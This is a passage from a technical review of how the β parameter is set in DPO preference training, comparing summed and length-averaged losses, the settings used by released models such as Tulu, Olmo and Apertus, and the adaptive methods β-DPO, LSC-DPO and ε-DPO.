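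A penalty on reference-generated text can push the policy away from the reference model. Sun (2026), in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, takes the response that the reference model generates by always picking the most likely next token, and lowers the policy's probability of that response whenever the policy still ranks the rejected response above the chosen one. Compared with DPO, this raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 41.8% to 46.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct, and from 66.9% to 78.2% for Gemma 2 9B. Sun chose the penalty's settings by their scores on the same benchmark, which probably inflates the gains. Still, the results suggest that some departures from the reference model are worth encouraging.

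Barla and colleagues instead train several policies on separate parts of the data. Their method, PEPO, takes the lowest probability any policy assigns to each response, with a correction for differences in scale, and rescales the results to sum to one. If one policy were the A policy and another the C policy, the minimum without the correction would be 0.01 for A and 10^−10 for C. After rescaling, A would have nearly all the probability.

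Unlike χPO's guarantee, PEPO's does not require the data to come from the reference model. This matters for datasets such as UltraFeedback, whose responses come from many other models. However, the proof covers only policies with a separate parameter for every response. Barla and colleagues report improvements over DPO on models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. Generating an answer requires several policies, though, and takes longer when their output probabilities differ. If the policies all start from the same model and generalize wrongly in the same way, taking the minimum gives little protection.

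## Beta in released models: Zephyr, Tulu and Olmo

Developers of open models have mostly used either the standard DPO loss or a version that averages over tokens. Neither computes a KL penalty, so β, the learning rate and the length of training have to limit how far the policy moves from the reference model. Published values of β range from 0.1 to 25, but much of that spread comes from the two losses putting β on different scales.

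Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization, with a learning rate of 10^−6. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 6*, developers did not find data and settings that made DPO work until autumn 2023, and Zephyr and Tulu 2 were among the first successes. Zephyr's developers at Hugging Face kept β at 0.1, halved the learning rate and made three passes over UltraFeedback. The Allen Institute reused these settings for Tulu 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters.

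Meta also chose a beta of 0.1 for Llama 3 in 2024, with a learning rate 20 times Zephyr's. It added supervised training on the chosen responses, with a weight of 0.2, and left formatting tokens out of the DPO loss. These included the end-of-response token, whose probability fell sharply in Liu and colleagues' Mistral runs.

The Allen Institute then switched to an averaged loss with β = 5, as *Tulu 3* (2024) and *Olmo 3* (2025) document. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, describe a Swiss model family that used both an averaged loss and online DPO. These are the main settings, with a dash where there is no single published value:

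| Model | Loss | β | Learning rate | Epochs | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DPO (2023) | summed | 0.1 | 10 × 10^−7 | – | SFT |
| Zephyr 7B (2023) | summed | 0.1 | 5 × 10^−7 | 3 | SFT |
| Tulu 2 (2023) | summed | 0.1 | 5 × 10^−7 | 3 | SFT |
| Llama 3 (2024) | summed | 0.1 | 100 × 10^−7 | – | SFT |
| Tulu 3 8B (2024) | averaged | 5 | 5 × 10^−7 | 1 | SFT |
| Tulu 3 70B (2024) | averaged | 5 | 2 × 10^−7 | 1 | SFT |
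| Olmo 3 7B Instruct (2025) | averaged | 5 | 10 × 10^−7 | 1 | SFT |
| Olmo 3 7B Think (2025) | averaged | 5 | 0.8 × 10^−7 | 1 | SFT |
| Olmo 3 32B Think (2025) | averaged | 5 | 0.7 × 10^−7 | 1 | SFT |
| Apertus 1.5 8B, online (2026) | summed | 0.1 | 50 × 10^−7 | 1 | after RL |
| Apertus 1.5 70B, offline (2026) | averaged | 25 | 10 × 10^−7 | 1 | after RL |
| Apertus 1.5 70B, online (2026) | summed | 0.1 | 25 × 10^−7 | 1 | after offline DPO |

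The Apertus online runs appear here as summed because Xu and colleagues describe only the offline loss as length-normalized.

The starting model is normally also the reference model, so the Tulu 3 developers could calculate its log-probabilities once, before training, and store them to save memory. Apertus 1.5 was trained with reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks with checkable answers before DPO, so its reference was presumably the RL model rather than an SFT model.

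### Summed and averaged log ratios

Standard DPO adds up the log ratios of all the tokens in a response. Length-normalized DPO divides each sum by the number of tokens, written |y|:

L = −log σ( β [ (1/|y_w|) log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − (1/|y_l|) log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ] )

*Tulu 3* and *Olmo 3* both give this formula and report β = 5 with it. If both responses have n tokens, the factor 1/n moves outside the brackets, leaving the standard loss with a coefficient of β/n. For 300-token responses, that is 5/300, or about 0.017. The equivalent value falls as responses get longer:

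| Tokens in each response | Averaged β = 5 | Averaged β = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 300 | 0.017 | 0.083 |
| 500 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 8,000 | 0.0006 | 0.003 |

Tulu 3's β of 5 applies to log-ratios averaged over tokens, so it is equivalent to Tulu 2's β of 0.1 only for 50-token responses. For longer responses, Tulu 3's effective β is smaller than Tulu 2's, although its nominal value is fifty times larger. Between 250 and 500 tokens, it is equivalent to 0.02 to 0.01, the range in which Liu and colleagues' two 7B models did best.

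The two losses also depend differently on response length. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token in the chosen response by 0.1 and lowers that of every token in the rejected one by 0.1. With an averaged β of 5, the quantity inside σ is 1 and the loss is 0.313, whatever the length. With a summed β of 0.1, the loss is also 0.313 for 50-token responses, but only 0.002 for 300-token ones. When responses are long, a small shift per token is therefore enough to bring the standard loss close to zero, while the averaged loss still trains the model to widen the gap.

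When the two responses differ in length, no single β for summed log-probabilities is equivalent to a β for averaged ones. For a chosen response of 800 tokens and a rejected one of 250, an averaged β of 5 gives coefficients of about 0.006 and 0.02 on the respective sums. In the unfiltered preference data for Olmo 3 Instruct, the chosen response was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one in about a fifth of pairs. The Olmo 3 developers capped the length difference at 100 tokens in chat and multi-turn data to get more concise answers, which also brings the two coefficients closer together.

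The averaged loss can still be derived, to a close approximation, from a KL-like objective. If the penalty in the RLHF objective is β times the average log ratio per token instead of β times the total, repeating DPO's derivation gives the loss above with an extra β/|y_w| − β/|y_l| inside σ. For responses of 600 and 200 tokens and β = 5, this term is −0.017, small enough to ignore. So β in the averaged loss roughly weights the average log ratio per token, while β in the summed loss weights the log ratio of the whole response.

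Converting β doesn't make standard and length-averaged training identical when responses vary in length. The standard loss adds up the gradients of all the tokens in a response, so long pairs tend to have more influence on an update. Averaging removes this effect. For example, a standard run at β = 0.017 would not reproduce an averaged run at β = 5 on data of mixed lengths, even if the average length were 300 tokens.

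### What the Tulu 3 developers tested

The Tulu 3 developers compared loss functions and settings on an early SFT model, using UltraFeedback and batches of 32 pairs. They took the candidate settings from earlier work, including Tulu 2.

| Loss | β | Learning rate | Epochs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, no DPO | – | – | – | 55.7 |
| Summed | 0.1 | 5 × 10^−7 | 3 | 55.2 |
| Averaged | 2 | 5 × 10^−7 | 3 | 46.8 |
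| Averaged | 5 | 5 × 10^−7 | 3 | 53.4 |
| Averaged | 10 | 5 × 10^−7 | 3 | 55.2 |
| Averaged | 15 | 5 × 10^−7 | 3 | 55.7 |
| Averaged | 5 | 1 × 10^−7 | 3 | 56.1 |
| Averaged | 5 | 5 × 10^−7 | 1 | 57.3 |

The developers concluded that only length-normalized DPO improved on the SFT model. The evidence for this is thin because the comparison includes only one run of the standard loss, with three epochs. At the same learning rate and number of epochs, that run beat the length-normalized loss with β = 2 and 5, tied with it at β = 10, and trailed it by half a point at β = 15, where the length-normalized loss only matched the SFT model. The length-normalized loss beat the SFT model only when the developers cut training to one epoch or lowered the learning rate, and the comparison includes neither change for the standard loss.

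The choice of 5 is just as uncertain. In the three-epoch runs at the higher learning rate, the score rose with β up to 15. Cutting training to one epoch raised the score at β = 5 by 3.9 points, but the developers didn't report one-epoch runs at β = 10 or 15. The results fit the idea that a larger β, a lower learning rate and fewer updates can partly replace one another as restraints.

For the 70-billion-parameter model, the developers kept β = 5 and tested learning rates. With one data mix, 5 × 10^−7 scored 72.7 and 2 × 10^−7 scored 71.2. With the final mix, 5 × 10^−7 scored 71.1 and 2 × 10^−7 scored 74.4, and they chose the lower rate.

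### How 0.1 and 5 became defaults

The Olmo 3 developers reused β = 5 without retesting it. They varied only the learning rate and the number of preference pairs. Scores on AlpacaEval and a set of logic puzzles improved up to about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, then stalled or fell. Scores on competition mathematics were still improving at that point. They therefore used dataset size as a form of early stopping.

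Olmo 3 applies the inherited β = 5 to responses of very different lengths. Olmo 3 Think writes long chains of reasoning, and its 7-billion-parameter version trained on sequences of up to 16,000 tokens. For an 8,000-token response, β = 5 is equivalent to a β of about 0.0006 on summed log-probabilities, about 27 times smaller than for a 300-token answer from the Instruct model. The Think models also used learning rates more than ten times lower than the Instruct models, so the shared β is a poor guide to how strongly the two recipes restrain the policy.

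*GroupDPO* (2026) tests β indirectly on the SFT model behind Olmo 3 7B Instruct. Its loss compares groups of eight responses, and most of the runs add supervised training.

| β | Math average, earlier checkpoint | Math average, end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.6 | 46.5 |
| 5 | 50.7 | 47.2 |
| 10 | 51.2 | 50.4 |
| 15 | 51.1 | 49.6 |

The four values of β performed almost equally well at the earlier checkpoints. A larger β mainly reduced the drop in performance from training too long. Without the supervised term, the run at β = 2 reached 38.2 and then fell to zero on every math test.

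Other researchers have also adopted β = 5. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) used it with an averaged loss and describes a search over learning rates and batch sizes, but not over β. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) used it for the older OLMo 2 7B, with batches of only 8 pairs.

Some papers still use the original β of 0.1. *3D-Properties* (2024) calls β the most sensitive parameter in DPO but sets it to 0.1, as part of the best combination found. *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (2026) adopts 0.1 as the "standard default" and a conservative starting point. Its chosen and rejected responses are very similar in meaning, which could well change the best β.

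### The Apertus sweeps

Xu and colleagues provide a better test of the two losses, because they varied β and the learning rate together for both. They started from the SFT version of an older model, Apertus 1.0 8B. For the averaged loss, they used batches of 128 pairs and measured the gain over the SFT model in points, averaged over 16 benchmarks:

| Learning rate | β = 2.5 | β = 5 | β = 25 | β = 50 | β = 100 |
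|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10^−7 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 5 × 10^−7 | no gain | 2.5 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| 10 × 10^−7 | no gain | no gain | 5.5 | 4.4 | 3.2 |

At the lowest of these learning rates, β = 5 was best, but at the higher rates it was too small. Olmo 3 7B Instruct was also trained with β = 5, a learning rate of 10^−6 and batches of 128, and DPO raised its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 21.8% to 43.3%. The same combination didn't improve the average on Apertus.

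The average obscures a trade-off between chat and reasoning scores. At a learning rate of 5 × 10^−7, lowering β from 25 to 5 raised the score on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, from 26.1 to 44.1, but reduced the score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, from 55.5 to 32.5. The SFT model had scored 5.1 on AlpacaEval and 54.1 on BIG-Bench Hard. A developer who looked only at AlpacaEval would have chosen a β of 5 over 25, despite the lower reasoning score.

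Xu and colleagues ran the standard loss only once with each of 60 combinations of β, learning rate and batch size. The best run used β = 0.05 and gained 4.1 points, 1.4 fewer than the best run with the averaged loss. The ten best standard runs used β between 0.01 and 0.1 and scored within half a point of one another. At 500 tokens, an averaged β of 25 is equivalent to a summed β of 0.05, so the two best settings may be closer in strength than they look.

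Xu and colleagues then used β = 25 for the offline stage of Apertus 1.5 70B, a much larger model that had already been through RL, without searching over β again. For online DPO on the 8-billion-parameter model, they fixed β at 0.1 and varied only the learning rate. The best rate, 5 × 10^−6, gained 4.4 points, compared with 3.3 at 1 × 10^−6 and 3.2 at 1 × 10^−5.

These online settings failed on the older 70-billion-parameter model. Its average answer shrank from 280 to 160 tokens, and its coding score dropped from 60.5 to 44.3. A learning rate of 2 × 10^−6 with β = 0.25 avoided both drops, but it's unclear which setting helped because both changed at once. The final 70B recipe returned to β = 0.1 with a learning rate of 2.5 × 10^−6, after an offline stage that had lengthened the answers. That combination does not appear in the published sweeps.

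### Choosing beta for a new model

Developers can use the published β values to choose a search range, provided they know which form of the loss each value was used with. For 300-token responses, using β = 5 in the standard (summed) loss would be like using 1,500 in the averaged loss, while using 0.1 in the averaged loss would be like using about 0.0003 in the standard one. For offline training, a reasonable first search would cover β from 0.01 to 0.1 for the summed loss, or from 5 to 25 for the averaged loss, with one epoch and several learning rates.

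The settings don't establish which value in that region is best. They come from models that turned out well enough to release, several developers never tested alternatives, and the β values don't show how far each policy moved from its reference model. The optimizer also matters because β scales the gradient too, as Kruzhilov showed.

A change in model size is another reason to test settings again. Mahadik and colleagues found that the ranking of settings could change sharply even between neighboring sizes of Qwen3. The best learning rate rose between model sizes of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, then declined up to 14 billion. This decline is consistent with the lower rate that the Tulu 3 developers chose for their larger model.

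Such a test need not take much compute. Mahadik and colleagues could rank settings usefully after 20 to 30% of a run, so trying four values of β at three learning rates would take about as much compute as three full runs. Short runs can miss a late collapse like the one in *GroupDPO*, so the best candidates still need full training. The developer also has to decide what to measure. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, with β = 0.01, a learning rate of 4 × 10^−7 did better on chat benchmarks and 2 × 10^−6 did better on tests of fixed skills.

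## β-DPO: changing beta from batch to batch

The recipes described so far use one β for a whole run. *β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) argues that the best value depends on the preference pairs, and recalculates β for every batch. A batch gets a larger β if the policy already separates its chosen and rejected responses widely, and a smaller one if it doesn't. The method beat standard DPO in the paper's experiments, but part of the gain came from a data filter, and later comparisons are mixed.

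### Close pairs and widely separated pairs

The idea came from an experiment on Anthropic's HH collection of about 170,000 dialogues. Wu and colleagues call its original pairs "low gap" because they assume two responses from the same assistant will be similar. To make "high gap" pairs, they kept each chosen response and replaced the rejected one with a response generated by a supervised fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B. They trained Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters for one epoch on each dataset. GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with the chosen responses in the test data.

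On the low-gap pairs, the win rate of the 1.4-billion-parameter model fell from 42% to 33% as β rose from 0.1 to 0.5. On the high-gap pairs, a higher β improved the win rate. An equal mixture of the two showed no simple trend. Wu and colleagues conclude that low-gap pairs carry more information and should get a small β, which lets the policy change more, while high-gap pairs need a large β to prevent overfitting.

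The datasets differed in more than the size of the quality gap. In the high-gap data, every rejected response came from a small Pythia model and every chosen one from a different assistant. The policy could learn to distinguish chosen from rejected responses by style alone, and training lowered the probability of text much like the policy's own. A cleaner test would vary the quality gap while drawing both responses from the same source.

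It's also doubtful that a small gap means good data. Wu and colleagues treat close pairs as high quality, but judges are more likely to mislabel a close pair than an obvious one. Another of their experiments supports this doubt. The best of three filters based on gradient size dropped the 20% of pairs with the largest gradients. These pairs had the smallest reward gaps, and Wu and colleagues suspect that many were labelled the wrong way round.

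During training, the method uses the reward gap M = β₀Δ as a proxy for how different two responses are, because it has no direct measure. Here β₀ is a fixed base value, usually 0.1. Before the first update, M is zero for every pair, regardless of the responses' quality. After that, it measures how far training has separated the two responses.

*Less is More* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between such implicit gaps and the gaps that a separate reward model assigns. Some pairs with a large positive implicit gap had a strongly negative external one. Implicit gaps from Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters agreed closely, so M seems to measure something consistent, but not quality as a separate reward model scores it. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, point out that researchers have improved training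 both by selecting pairs with large external gaps and by selecting pairs with small implicit gaps. These two criteria can give the same pair opposite ratings.

### The algorithm

For each batch, normally of 64 pairs, β-DPO does the following:

1. Compute M = β₀Δ for every pair.
2. Update a running mean, M₀ ← 0.9 M₀ + 0.1 · mean(M), and a running standard deviation s in the same way.
3. Keep 80% of the pairs, drawn at random without replacement, with weights proportional to exp( −(M − M₀)² / 2s² ).
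4. Set β = [ 1 + α( mean(M) − M₀ ) ] · β₀.
5. Take an ordinary DPO step on the remaining pairs with this β.

Step 3 filters pairs by how far their M is from M₀. A pair two standard deviations from M₀ has 14% of the weight of a pair at M₀, and a pair three standard deviations away has 1%. Wu and colleagues want to remove pairs with a very high M because the policy has little left to learn from them, and pairs with a very low M because their labels may be wrong.

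The number α controls how strongly β responds to the batch. Performance usually peaked with α between 0.6 and 1.0. Take α = 0.6, β₀ = 0.1 and a running mean of 1 before the batch arrives, and suppose the filter leaves the batch's mean unchanged:

| | Low-gap batch | High-gap batch |
|---|---|---|
| Mean M | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| M₀ after the update | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| Mean M − M₀ | −0.45 | 0.90 |
| β | 0.073 | 0.154 |

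These batches are more extreme than most. Shuffling gives every batch a similar mix of pairs, so the mean of M varies mostly by chance. If M has a standard deviation of 2 across pairs, the mean of 51 pairs has a standard deviation of 0.28, and β typically stays within about 0.02 of its base value. β also doesn't drift over the run, because M₀ rises along with M as training widens the margins.

### What the new beta does to an update

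Wu and colleagues say that a low β allows "assertive" updates and a high β makes them cautious. This describes where training ends up if a pair keeps the same β for many updates. In a single epoch, however, each pair appears at most once, so its β only sets the weight of one update.

The gradient formula gives this weight as β · σ(−βΔ). Suppose every pair in the low-gap batch above has a margin of 5 and every pair in the high-gap batch has a margin of 20. With β fixed at 0.1, the weights are 0.038 and 0.012. With the new values of β, they are 0.030 and 0.007. The rule makes both updates smaller, even the low-gap batch's, which it is supposed to make more assertive. But it increases the low-gap batch's weight relative to the high-gap batch's, from 3.2 times to 4.4 times. Adam doesn't cancel this effect, because the factor by which the rule scales the gradient changes from one batch to the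 next.

So in a one-epoch run, β-DPO works more like batch weighting than like a changing KL penalty. It may still help, but an improvement wouldn't show that the policy needed a looser constraint on some pairs and a tighter one on others.

### One beta per run, per batch or per pair

Calculating β separately for each pair looks like the more natural design, since a batch can contain both close and obvious pairs. Wu and colleagues tested this by applying the formula in step 4 to each pair's own M. They trained on mixtures of the low-gap and high-gap data and measured win rates in percent:

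| Share of high-gap pairs | Fixed β | β per batch | β per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50.17 | 57.68 | 49.18 |
| 40% | 29.15 | 34.92 | 16.82 |

The batch rule beat the fixed β by 5.6 points with 20% high-gap pairs and by 3.3 points with 30%. The per-pair rule did slightly worse than a fixed β at 10%, and its performance collapsed at 40%.

Wu and colleagues attribute the per-pair rule's problems to outliers. A pair with an extreme M gets an extreme β, which causes disproportionate updates that push its M further out. Averaging over a batch dampens these extremes. After training, the distribution of M was indeed wider with the per-pair rule than with the batch rule.

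The formula itself suggests a more specific problem. With α = 0.6, β₀ = 0.1 and M₀ = 1, it gives these values for single pairs:

| Margin Δ | M | β from the formula | Update weight | Weight with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −1 | −0.02 | −0.009 | 0.073 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.020 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.16 | 0.006 | 0.012 |

For the pair with a margin of −10, β is negative, so the update lowers the margin further, training the policy towards the rejected response. Standard DPO would give that pair the largest weight of the four. If the label is wrong, ignoring the pair may be wise, but if the pair is merely difficult, the policy learns the opposite of what the judge preferred. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, criticizes the linear rule because it can produce negative values even for whole batches. Negative values should be much rarer for batches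 than for single pairs, because batch means vary less.

The published formula sets no lower limit on β, but the code may have had one. In one test, Wu and colleagues held M₀ constant instead of updating it. M is zero for every pair at the start of training, so with M₀ = 10 the formula makes β negative unless α is below 0.1. That run still reached a win rate of 56.8%, close to the 57.1% of the version with a moving average. Either α was far below the recommended range or something kept β positive. Without knowing which, it's hard to say how much of the per-pair collapse came from updates reversed by a negative β.

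Wu and colleagues also did not report an important baseline for the mixture experiment, the best fixed β for each mixture. They had found that a higher β works better on high-gap data. With β fixed, the win rate fell by almost 19 points between 30% and 40% high-gap pairs, far more than the batch rule ever gained. A better fixed β might have recovered some of that loss.

The batch rule also did better than the per-pair rule when M came from an outside reward model. These runs used SimPO, a related loss that has no reference model and averages log-probabilities over tokens. With the reward model ArmoRM, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 53.7% for a fixed β, 54.9% for the batch rule and 49.1% for the per-pair rule. Poor implicit rewards therefore can't fully explain why the per-pair rule did worse. Other per-pair methods with different rules, including ε-DPO, have done better.

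### How much of the gain comes from the filter

Wu and colleagues also tested the changing β and the filter separately on the original HH data. These are the win rates in percent for the smallest and largest models:

| Method | Pythia 410M | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.19 | 51.51 |
| DPO with changing β | 27.15 | 55.19 |
| DPO with the filter | 29.03 | 53.42 |
| β-DPO (both) | 30.18 | 57.07 |

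The two parts contribute almost independently, since their separate gains nearly add up to the combined gain. The filter accounts for about three-quarters of the improvement in the smallest model, while the changing β accounts for about two-thirds in the largest. At 1.4 billion parameters, the changing β alone added only 0.7 points, while the two together added 5.9. Wu and colleagues suggest that small models benefit more from filtering because they have less capacity to learn from difficult data.

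These differences are uncertain because the evaluation used a subset of the test prompts. If the subset contained a few hundred prompts, each win rate has a standard error of two to three points. On TL;DR summaries, where Wu and colleagues think the labels are noisier, the filter mattered more than the changing β.

The mixture experiment doesn't separate the two parts so clearly. Wu and colleagues say it compares two versions of β-DPO with standard DPO, and β-DPO normally includes the filter. If the filter was on, it accounts for some of the batch rule's advantage over a fixed β. The comparison between the batch and per-pair rules would be unaffected as long as both used the filter.

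### Later tests of β-DPO

Wu and colleagues report that β-DPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 21.0% to 23.6% for Mistral 7B Instruct and from 40.4% to 43.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct. In *LSC-DPO*, Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) found no such gain when they trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B on UltraFeedback for one epoch, after their own supervised fine-tuning. β-DPO scored lower than DPO on both models, with 16.6% against 19.2% on Llama and 16.4% against 17.2% on Qwen. Each score had a standard error of 1.0 to 1.2 points, so neither difference is decisive.

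More informative is what happened when they changed the starting value of β, which serves as β₀ in β-DPO. These are the Llama scores:

| Starting β | DPO | β-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 19.2 | 16.6 |
| 0.05 | 10.4 | 10.5 |
| 0.1 | 8.7 | 10.8 |
| 0.3 | 8.3 | 7.3 |
| 0.8 | 6.6 | 6.9 |

With its usual base value of 0.1, β-DPO beat DPO by about two points, but both scored far below DPO with β = 0.01. The base value mattered much more than the batch-to-batch adjustment. This is expected from the formula, which keeps β close to β₀, so a poor choice of β₀ affects the whole run.

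β-DPO did better in summarization. Rho trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TL;DR and tuned the base β for every method over 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Rho's own method, which weights each pair according to a separate reward model, beat standard DPO by 31 to 35 points, counting wins minus losses, but beat β-DPO by only 2 to 11. β-DPO was therefore probably well ahead of DPO. This agrees with the original TL;DR results, and there the filter did most of the work. Rho objects to the filter, though, because it can throw away useful pairs.

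According to *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the batch rule also depends strongly on the size of the micro-batch, the group of pairs processed at one time. A mean over four pairs varies four times as much as a mean over 64. If the code computes β for each micro-batch, a developer who uses smaller micro-batches to save memory also moves the method closer to the per-pair version that collapsed.

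### Lowering beta during a run

β-DPO moves β up and down around a constant. A schedule instead changes it steadily as training proceeds, much as developers already do with the learning rate. Qu and colleagues tested three schedules on Llama 3 8B, all starting at β = 0.01 and ending at the same final value:

| Method | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Fixed β | 19.2 |
| Linear schedule | 19.7 |
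| Exponential schedule | 20.3 |
| Cosine schedule | 19.1 |
| LSC-DPO | 22.7 |

None of the three schedules clearly beat a fixed β, given the standard errors. They took their final value from LSC-DPO, the method that Qu and colleagues propose, which sets β by feedback. It aims to keep βΔ near a target z*, so that the factor σ(−βΔ) in the gradient doesn't fade as the margins grow. After each batch, it updates β as follows:

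β ← β · exp( −η( β · mean(Δ) − z* ) )

Here η is the adjustment rate, set to 0.1, and z* was 0.4 for Llama. If the mean margin Δ is 60 and β is 0.01, then βΔ is 0.6 and the exponent is −0.02, so β falls by 2%. Unlike β-DPO's linear formula, this one cannot make β negative. The adjustment begins only once σ(−βΔ) falls to a chosen threshold, so β stays constant early in training.

β-DPO raises β for a batch with an unusually large margin, whereas LSC-DPO lowers β whenever βΔ is above the target. Since margins grow during training, β falls over an LSC-DPO run. In the run with β fixed at 0.01, σ(−βΔ) settled at 0.343, which corresponds to a margin of about 65. At that margin, β would have to drop to about 0.006 to bring βΔ down to 0.4.

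LSC-DPO beat DPO by 3.5 points on Llama and 4.9 on Qwen. It was also less sensitive to the starting value of β. Starting from 0.1, it scored 19.1% on Llama, compared with 8.7% for DPO at the same value. DPO scored almost exactly as well as this with β = 0.01, so much of the benefit may come from reaching a small β. A fixed β below 0.01 might achieve some of the same gain. Qu and colleagues didn't test one, although the earlier sweep with tuned learning rates had found 0.003 best for Llama 3.1 8B on the same dataset.

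The target needs tuning too. On Llama, a target of 0.2 gave a score of 4.3%, below the SFT model's 6.8%. On Qwen, raising the target from 0.35 to 0.40 reduced the score from 22.1% to 18.9%. Qu and colleagues found the approximate range on separate HH data, but their main results use the target that scored best on AlpacaEval 2 for each model. This probably overstates the method's performance somewhat.

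### Does the order of beta values matter?

If β changes during a run, the final policy might depend on the earlier values as well as the last one. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Marco Pollanen tested this on Mistral 7B, starting from the pre-trained model without supervised fine-tuning. Pollanen compared 200 updates at β = 0.01 with 200 updates at β = 0.02 followed by another 200 at β = 0.01. Both schedules used LoRA, AdamW, a learning rate of 5 × 10^−5, batches of four pairs and the same five random seeds.

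The tests included only three questions on logic, four on output format, and two on sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claims). The score is the log-probability per token of a correct answer minus that of an incorrect one, so it is positive when the model favors the correct answer.

| Test | β = 0.01 only | β = 0.02, then 0.01 | Difference | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
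| Logic | 0.29 | −0.12 | −0.41 | 1.45 | 0.032 |
| Format | −0.76 | −1.02 | −0.26 | 1.65 | 0.021 |
| Sycophancy | −0.75 | −1.71 | −0.96 | 0.92 | 0.109 |

The effect size is the average difference between the two schedules divided by the standard deviation of that difference across seeds. These are large effects, and the direction was the same for all five seeds. But five seeds is a small sample, and a rank-based test on the logic scores gave p = 0.0625, the lowest value possible with five pairs of runs. Neither of the two smaller p-values in the table would remain significant after a standard correction for three comparisons.

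Pollanen concludes that training at a higher β causes a decline that persists after β is lowered, and calls this hysteresis, the physics term for a system's state depending on its history. The experiment holds the final β, the seeds and the evaluation constant, but the two-stage schedule has twice as many updates. Pollanen reports no run of 400 updates at β = 0.01, so longer training alone could have caused the decline.

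The main sweep in the same paper makes this explanation more plausible. There, 200 updates at β = 0.02 gave a logic score of −0.02, only 0.06 lower than at β = 0.01, whereas the two-stage schedule lowered the score by 0.41. But the sweep mostly used one seed, and results varied a lot between seeds. At β = 0.01, the sweep's sycophancy score was 1.25, while the five-seed average for the same setting was −0.75.

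The interpretation also depends on what β means. Pollanen reads a larger β as stronger preference pressure, so on that reading the two-stage schedule starts with high pressure and then relaxes it. *SP^2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats β similarly, giving pairs with clearer differences a larger β so that the policy learns more from them. Wu and colleagues also give such pairs a larger β, but they do it to protect the policy from overfitting.

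On the standard reading, Pollanen's two-stage schedule starts with the tighter constraint and then loosens it. Lowering β lets training widen large margins again. As a result, the policy may have ended further from its reference model than the policy trained for 200 updates, but Pollanen did not measure the KL divergence. Extra gradient pressure at β = 0.02 is a less likely cause, because AdamW largely cancels a constant factor in the gradient.

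Lowering β during training doesn't always harm reasoning. In the LSC-DPO run on Llama, β must have fallen to keep βΔ near its target. The model averaged 65.5% on six tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 65.7% with β fixed at 0.01 and 62.2% for the SFT model. That run started from an SFT model and used a learning rate 100 times lower than Pollanen's, so it doesn't rule out hysteresis in the Mistral experiment. A run of 400 updates at a constant β = 0.01 would show how much of the decline came from longer training, and swapping the two β values would test whether their order matters.

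## ε-DPO: a separate beta for each preference pair

*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) proposes ε-DPO, which adjusts β separately for each preference pair. A per-pair rule had made results worse in the β-DPO experiments, but ε-DPO did well on chat benchmarks. It uses a different signal from β-DPO and changes β by only about 1% at a time. For the same pair, it tends to move β in the opposite direction from β-DPO.

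### Would a slightly different beta separate the pair better?

For each pair, ε-DPO estimates how well the policy would separate the two responses if training had used a slightly smaller β, β/(1 + ε), or a slightly larger one, β/(1 − ε), where ε is a small number such as 0.01. It measures separation by the policy's log-probability gap, log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x).

- If the gap shrinks steadily from the smaller β to the larger one, the pair gets β/(1 + ε).
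- If the gap grows steadily, the pair gets β/(1 − ε).
- Otherwise the pair keeps the current β.

The average of the values used in a batch becomes the current β for the next batch.

Finding the true gaps would require training two more models. Lee and colleagues estimate them with a formula from decoding-time realignment, a technique that Tianlin Liu and colleagues published in 2024. It imitates a model trained with a different KL penalty while generating text, without any retraining. By the formula for π*, dividing β by a number λ multiplies r/β by λ, so

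π*_{β/λ}(y|x) ∝ π*_β(y|x)^λ · π_ref(y|x)^(1−λ)

This is exact for whole responses, but making the probabilities add up to one would again require a sum over every possible response. The approximation therefore applies the formula to one token at a time, where the sum covers only the vocabulary. Language models give each possible next token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. In terms of logits f, the formula becomes a simple mixture:

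f_{β/λ} ≈ λ · f_θ + (1 − λ) · f_ref

Here λ is 1 + ε for the smaller β and 1 − ε for the larger one. DPO already runs both models on both responses, so the test needs no extra forward passes.

The formula holds for the optimal policy at the current β. Lee and colleagues assume that the policy in training is close enough to that optimum, but early in training it isn't. Before the first update, the policy equals the reference model, so all three gaps are the same and β stays the same for every pair. After that, the mixture makes the change from the reference model 1% larger or smaller. This calculation doesn't use β, so for a given policy and reference model, the decisions about changing β are the same whatever its current value. Lee and colleagues found that large values of ε tended to lower scores early in training, and they suspect that the estimate is unreliable at that stage.

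### What the test measures

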